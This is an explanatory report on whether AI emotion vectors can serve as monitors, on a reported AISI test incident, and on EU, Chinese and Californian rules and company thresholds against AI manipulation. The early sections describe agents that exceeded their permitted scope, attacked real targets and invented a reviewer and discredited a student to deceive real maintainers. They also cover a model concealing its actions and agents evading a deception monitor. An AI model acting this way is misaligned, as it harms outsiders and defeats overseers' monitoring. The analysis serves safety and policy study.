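Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track situations that people describe in emotional words, rather than emotions themselves. The "desperate" vector would then represent having few options left and no clear way forward. Strengthening it would make the model act as characters in that position tend to act, without any emotion causing the behavior.

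Peiris bases much of this argument on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model was stuck on a proof, the "desperate" signal rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial answer. Signals for hope and satisfaction followed, although the proof was wrong. The signals may track whether the model has a way forward, or they may represent relief after it wrongly believes it has succeeded. This evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a person who made the same mistake would also be relieved.

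Strengthening positive emotions in Mythos Preview increased one kind of destructive action, while strengthening negative ones reduced it, so adding calm or cheerfulness can't be a general safety measure, whatever the explanation. In the same tests, strengthening the trait "perfectionist" had an effect similar to strengthening negative emotions. Perfectionism isn't an emotion, so both may have made the model treat its situation as calling for care.

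Anthropic suggests that a surge in the "desperate" emotion vector inside a model could serve as an early warning of deception. But if deception depends on other features of a situation, such as whether anyone is watching, an agent could deceive people without triggering that warning. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in cases where Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had reported only other kinds of measurement for those cases. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment, that would be strong evidence against relying on them as a monitor.

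### Products of the test or warnings

AISI arguably created the conditions for the incident. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody told the agents not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. Willison calls the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions.

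The agent may also have thought that the people were part of the exercise. It seems to have wrongly believed that the program was connected to its task, and AISI says the evidence about what it understood is mixed. If it thought Demir was a fictional character, the incident is weaker evidence that it would deceive people it believes are real. But Demir and the maintainers were real, and the agent's confusion was part of the danger to them.

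The number of incidents doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about 21%, and accounted for all but one of the ten runs with such actions. But these runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single sustained effort, and not all of them involved deceiving a person.

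Test design explains the hacking better than it explains the deception. The agents had a security challenge to solve, so it is not very surprising that they attacked something. But nobody told them to invent a reviewer or discredit a student, and in some runs an agent took unauthorised actions even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Filters against cyberattacks might have stopped the malicious code and removed the reason for the lies, but they would not necessarily stop an agent from inventing a satisfied customer to sell a boiler.

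Many of the conditions that critics point to could also occur outside a laboratory. A business may give an agent internet access and a difficult target without listing forbidden tactics, because it doesn't expect the agent to lie. Filters and clearer instructions would help, but a test without them still shows what behavior they have to prevent.

A case from February 2026 may show similar pressure outside a test. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer who rejected code from an AI agent of unknown ownership. The agent then published an article attacking him, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. The developer describes the agent as autonomous, but a commenter on Schneier's site points out that nobody can know this without seeing its instructions. If its owner told it to attack anyone who rejected its work, then the owner was using the agent to harass the developer.

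AISI had the instructions and a record of the agent's actions, which were missing in that case, so it could repeat the challenge in a closed network with simulated maintainers and change one condition at a time. If the deception stopped once the agent had a solvable task, the faulty instructions would be the likely cause. If it continued after the agent was explicitly told not to deceive anyone, better instructions would not be enough to prevent it. The agent would also have to believe that the simulated maintainers were real, or the experiment would leave open the same question as the original incident.

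## Laws, company thresholds and design choices that limit AI influence

The European Union bans manipulative AI only when it is likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover most everyday sales pressure from chatbots. Laws in the EU and California also require companies to tell people they are talking to an AI. Disclosure helps against impersonation but seems to do little against persuasion. The measures with better experimental support change how the model behaves, but few laws require them.

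### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and three of the bans concern emotion and influence. Companies that violate them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first ban covers harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, list four conditions that must all hold:

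- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The law can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because these earn approval during training, as the models did in Williams and Carroll's experiments. But if the manipulation is only incidental, a company can defend itself by showing that it took appropriate precautions.

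The last condition, significant harm, excludes many cases. Authorities consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission says the ban could cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. It would not cover an app that keeps people engaged by seeming human but doesn't cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The ban would therefore probably not prohibit an app from emotionally pressuring users when they say goodbye, unless an authority could link that pressure to significant harm.

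The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment may count as a vulnerable situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under the first ban. Isolated people may face the greatest risk of depending on a companion app, but the second ban protects them only if they also belong to one of the listed groups.

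The third ban forbids inferring emotions at work and in education, whether or not this causes harm. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' anger. The ban also protects job applicants. It has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. For example, an employer may not monitor staff for burnout. Detecting a driver's fatigue is allowed because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion.

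This ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as someone's face, voice or way of typing. It does not cover software that infers emotion from the words of an employee's emails, though data protection law still applies. Chatbots also usually infer emotion from words, so their most common method falls outside the ban.

It is too early to say how well these bans work. The Commission illustrates them with hypothetical cases rather than decisions under the Act, and says authorities should interpret them narrowly because the fines are high.

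### A warm sales agent that senses anxiety

Suppose the heating firm also sells boilers in Ireland. Its assistant is warm and says only true things, but when it detects that a customer is anxious, it quotes her €300 more for a boiler than it would quote a calm customer.

The European Commission accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions, provided the system is open about its objectives and gives people accurate information. However, the EU's Court of Justice has held under consumer law that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

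The agent is manipulative because it secretly uses her anxiety. The Commission gives a very similar example, in which a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. In its contrasting example of persuasion, a system analyses customers' emotions to support them better, and the customers know it is doing so.

An authority would still have to show that the tactic changed her decision. If the boiler needed only a new valve and fear led her to replace the whole boiler, the case would be fairly strong. If the boiler was beyond repair, she might have bought a new one anyway, and the firm could argue that the tactic changed only the price.

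The harm would also have to be significant. Overcharging a typical household by €300 might not qualify. The number of people affected also matters, but the Commission says that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A firm that overcharged 10,000 customers by this amount would gain €3 million and might still not break the ban. If the agent exploited a customer's heavy debt, the second ban might apply.

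The third ban does not apply, because she is a customer and not an employee. But a separate rule on emotion recognition may require the firm to tell her about it, depending on how the agent detects her anxiety:

| What the agent does | Does the manipulation ban apply? | Must the firm disclose emotion recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Infers anxiety from her words and answers her safety question | No | No |
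| Infers anxiety from her words and secretly raises the price | Only if significant harm is likely | No |
| Infers anxiety from her voice and secretly raises the price | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes |

Even in the last case, the AI Act doesn't require the firm to say why it analyses her voice, though data protection law may. The Act classes this kind of voice analysis as high-risk, but the stricter duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

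The AI Act's bans probably would not apply to this agent in most cases. The customer may have a better chance under ordinary consumer law, which is older and has no threshold of significant harm. Its test is whether an unfair practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling a chatbot an "assistant". No notice is necessary if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The standard is stricter for companies whose audience is likely to include children or older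 people.

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary when people may become attached to the system, as with companion apps, or could easily be misled, as with financial and health advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. This rule would bar a commercial chatbot from denying that it is an AI, which the models in the romance-scam study did when told to keep up a human persona.

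AI agents that deal with people must also disclose whom they represent. If a customer's agent contacts a human salesperson, it must say that it is an AI working for the customer, but it need not reveal how much she is willing to pay. The rule does not cover exchanges between agents if no person is meant to see the results.

A message that an AI drafts and a person properly reviews and sends does not need such a disclosure notice. This lets office workers use AI to write ordinary emails, but it also lets salespeople use AI to make every message more persuasive without telling customers. Romance scammers use AI in much the same way, but they would be unlikely to obey a disclosure rule anyway.

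Disclosure may well help when influence depends on a false identity. Participants in the week-long scam study trusted an agent they believed to be human, and might have trusted it less if they had known it was an AI. The researchers did not test this, because they told participants only at the end.

Disclosure limits influence much less when the influence comes from the message itself. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions shifted. The study used written messages, so it doesn't show what a label would do in a long conversation.

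Research on conversations has produced similar findings. Participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, but many still became attached to it. In the study of fund choices by Greubel and colleagues, even disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence.

Knowing that a manager is an AI can make people either less or more willing to accept its decisions. In the pay-cut experiments, people followed unfair instructions from an AI less closely than those from a human, so disclosure might make employees less likely to follow an AI's orders. But the Minecraft workers were more willing to accept a disappointing rating from an AI than from a human, so disclosure could also make employees less likely to challenge an unfair appraisal.

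Repeating the notice may not help much either. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see too often. It recommends adjusting notices to the situation, but gives no experimental evidence that reminders reduce attachment or bad decisions.

From 2 December 2026, AI systems that were already on the market before August will also have to comply with the Act's marking and detection requirements (European Commission, 2026). The marks are for software to read, so they could help platforms find AI-generated content, but they don't replace a notice that people can see.

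### China's rules for emotional chatbots

China regulates companion services more directly. Five government bodies published the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles in continuous emotional interaction.

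The services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits. Article 13 of the Measures also requires providers to promptly identify risks to users and respond to them (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These duties address harm that can develop over many conversations, which a single notice at the start would do little to prevent.

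Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave. Some companion apps pressure users as they leave, and an easy exit alone may not be enough to counter that pressure. Participants in the farewell experiment could leave immediately, but many stayed to see what the chatbot would say. To stop this tactic, a regulator would also have to control what the chatbot writes after a user says goodbye.

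The rules probably don't cover the heating assistant. *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, a brief from the technology consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, reports that the final version excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools. That makes sense if the main concern is emotional dependence, which a customer is unlikely to develop while buying a boiler, but a service bot can still use a customer's fear to sell her something.

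The Measures have been in force for less than three months, so there has been little time to find out whether users are safer. A fair test would compare the change in users' dependence and distress from before July to after it with the change at similar services outside China, because new models and new users could also affect the results.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243) in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice when a reasonable person might believe that the chatbot is human. Operators must also have a procedure, published on their website, for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

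The law gives minors more protection. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and suggest a break every three hours during continuous use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Someone could become attached to a chatbot without ever seeing a reminder, since adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues developed attachment with at most 200 minutes of conversation each, spread over a month. A break might still help a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night.

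An earlier version of the bill included a duty to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law omits this rule, which could have covered a chatbot that urged users to stay after they said goodbye. Legislators also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games. A later analysis by the California Legislature reports that the bill lost some support because of the changes.

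From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of times they referred users to crisis services. This figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the system has become better at recognising it. To judge whether the procedure works, researchers would also need to know how many users in danger the system missed and whether those it referred got help. The law also lets people injured by a violation sue, which may give operators a stronger reason to comply than the reports do.

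### Rules against invented licences

Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 489, has prohibited AI developers and operators from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing the advice. A chatbot that calls itself a licensed therapist would violate this rule even if its advice were sound.

This protects people who cannot judge the advice and rely on the licence instead. But the law covers only health care, so it would not stop a chatbot from posing as a licensed gas engineer or financial adviser, though general laws against deception might. The health care law also can't stop people from deferring to a chatbot that sounds knowledgeable but claims no licence. Measuring the law's effect would require asking chatbots about their qualifications before and after enforcement.

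### Company thresholds and the EU code

Most of these laws apply to a product or how a company uses it. Developers also set ability thresholds for the models themselves, at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need special attention.

Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. King says it is meant to track models that people could misuse to systematically change users' beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold addresses deliberate, large-scale manipulation, such as a chatbot that pushes thousands of people into ruinous investments.

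Two of the dangers covered earlier don't fit that description well. In most romance scams, a worker sends messages drafted by a model, so the victim doesn't interact with the AI directly. And when an agent makes up a reviewer without being told to, nobody is misusing it in the ordinary sense. A developer that tested only for the described threat could miss both.

It is also difficult to decide when a model has crossed such a threshold. In DeepMind's experiments, success in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, so a single score could hide a dangerous ability. The experiments took place under controlled conditions, and the results may not predict behaviour in real life. They also measured what the model could do and did not test whether safeguards would stop it. DeepMind plans to extend this research to AI agents.

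The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

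Developers that sign this chapter must set levels of risk in advance and assess their models against them. But they largely choose those levels themselves, so two companies could test similar models for manipulation and reach different conclusions. Tests carried out under the code could also miss manipulation.

In 2024, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main risks in its Preparedness Framework and rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. It removed the category in April 2025. The revised framework tracks only risks that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that meet further conditions, such as being measurable and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

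One argument for this approach is that the danger of a persuasive chatbot depends heavily on who uses it, for what purpose and how many people it reaches. A test of the model alone can't reveal these things. A developer can see some of them by monitoring its service, but only after release, and monitoring doesn't work for a model that others can download and run themselves.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, told Fortune at the time that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, told the magazine that it ignored the danger to particular people, such as children. This is a weakness of thresholds based on catastrophe, because a chatbot could seriously harm many individuals without causing a sudden disaster.

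The change matters less in Europe, because OpenAI has signed the EU code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Under its own framework, OpenAI handles persuasion through its usage rules.

### Warnings and accuracy rules

A warning about how an AI might try to influence people tells them more than a notice that they are talking to an AI. The 2026 study of a light-touch literacy intervention found that such warnings gave some protection against political persuasion. But a company could give the more specific of the study's two warnings only if it knew the model's goal and was willing to reveal it, and a manipulative company would not be willing.

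A warning that made people equally sceptical of an AI's right and wrong answers would reduce the benefit of its advice as well as the harm. Researchers should therefore test whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad, as well as whether it makes them harder to persuade.

Requiring a model to be accurate is a more selective limit. In 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o's standard safeguards did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them, because the case for a conspiracy theory usually depends on false claims.

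Fact-checking would do less against one-sided arguments that are true. In the large British study, invented claims did not make a model more persuasive, so removing false claims might not make it much less persuasive, though people would learn fewer falsehoods. A sales agent that says only true things would pass every fact check, because a fact check examines its statements and not its timing or prices.

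### Designing chatbots that let people go

The simplest safeguard against pressure to stay is for a companion app to answer a goodbye with an ordinary farewell. In the Jessie experiment, people who got this reply left almost at once. A regulator could check an app's replies by saying goodbye to it a few hundred times.

Attachment that grows over weeks is harder to limit. The closest test is Kirk and colleagues' steering experiment. People who used relationship-avoiding models were less attached on most measures than people who used relationship-seeking ones, with no apparent harm to their wellbeing.

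A company that makes such a change may lose some users, because people found the colder models less engaging, especially at first. A company that charges by the month might accept that loss, but one that earns money from every extra minute of conversation has more reason to keep its chatbot clingy.

Developers could also limit how much a model says. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI debater lost its lead over coached humans when it had to give short, slow replies. But a strict limit would make the model less useful to someone who wants a thorough explanation. It may make more sense for political topics, where many claims at once are hard to check, than for a question about a faulty boiler.

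All these safeguards depend on whoever controls the model. Product rules can protect users of large commercial services, but they do little against a scammer who runs his own model.
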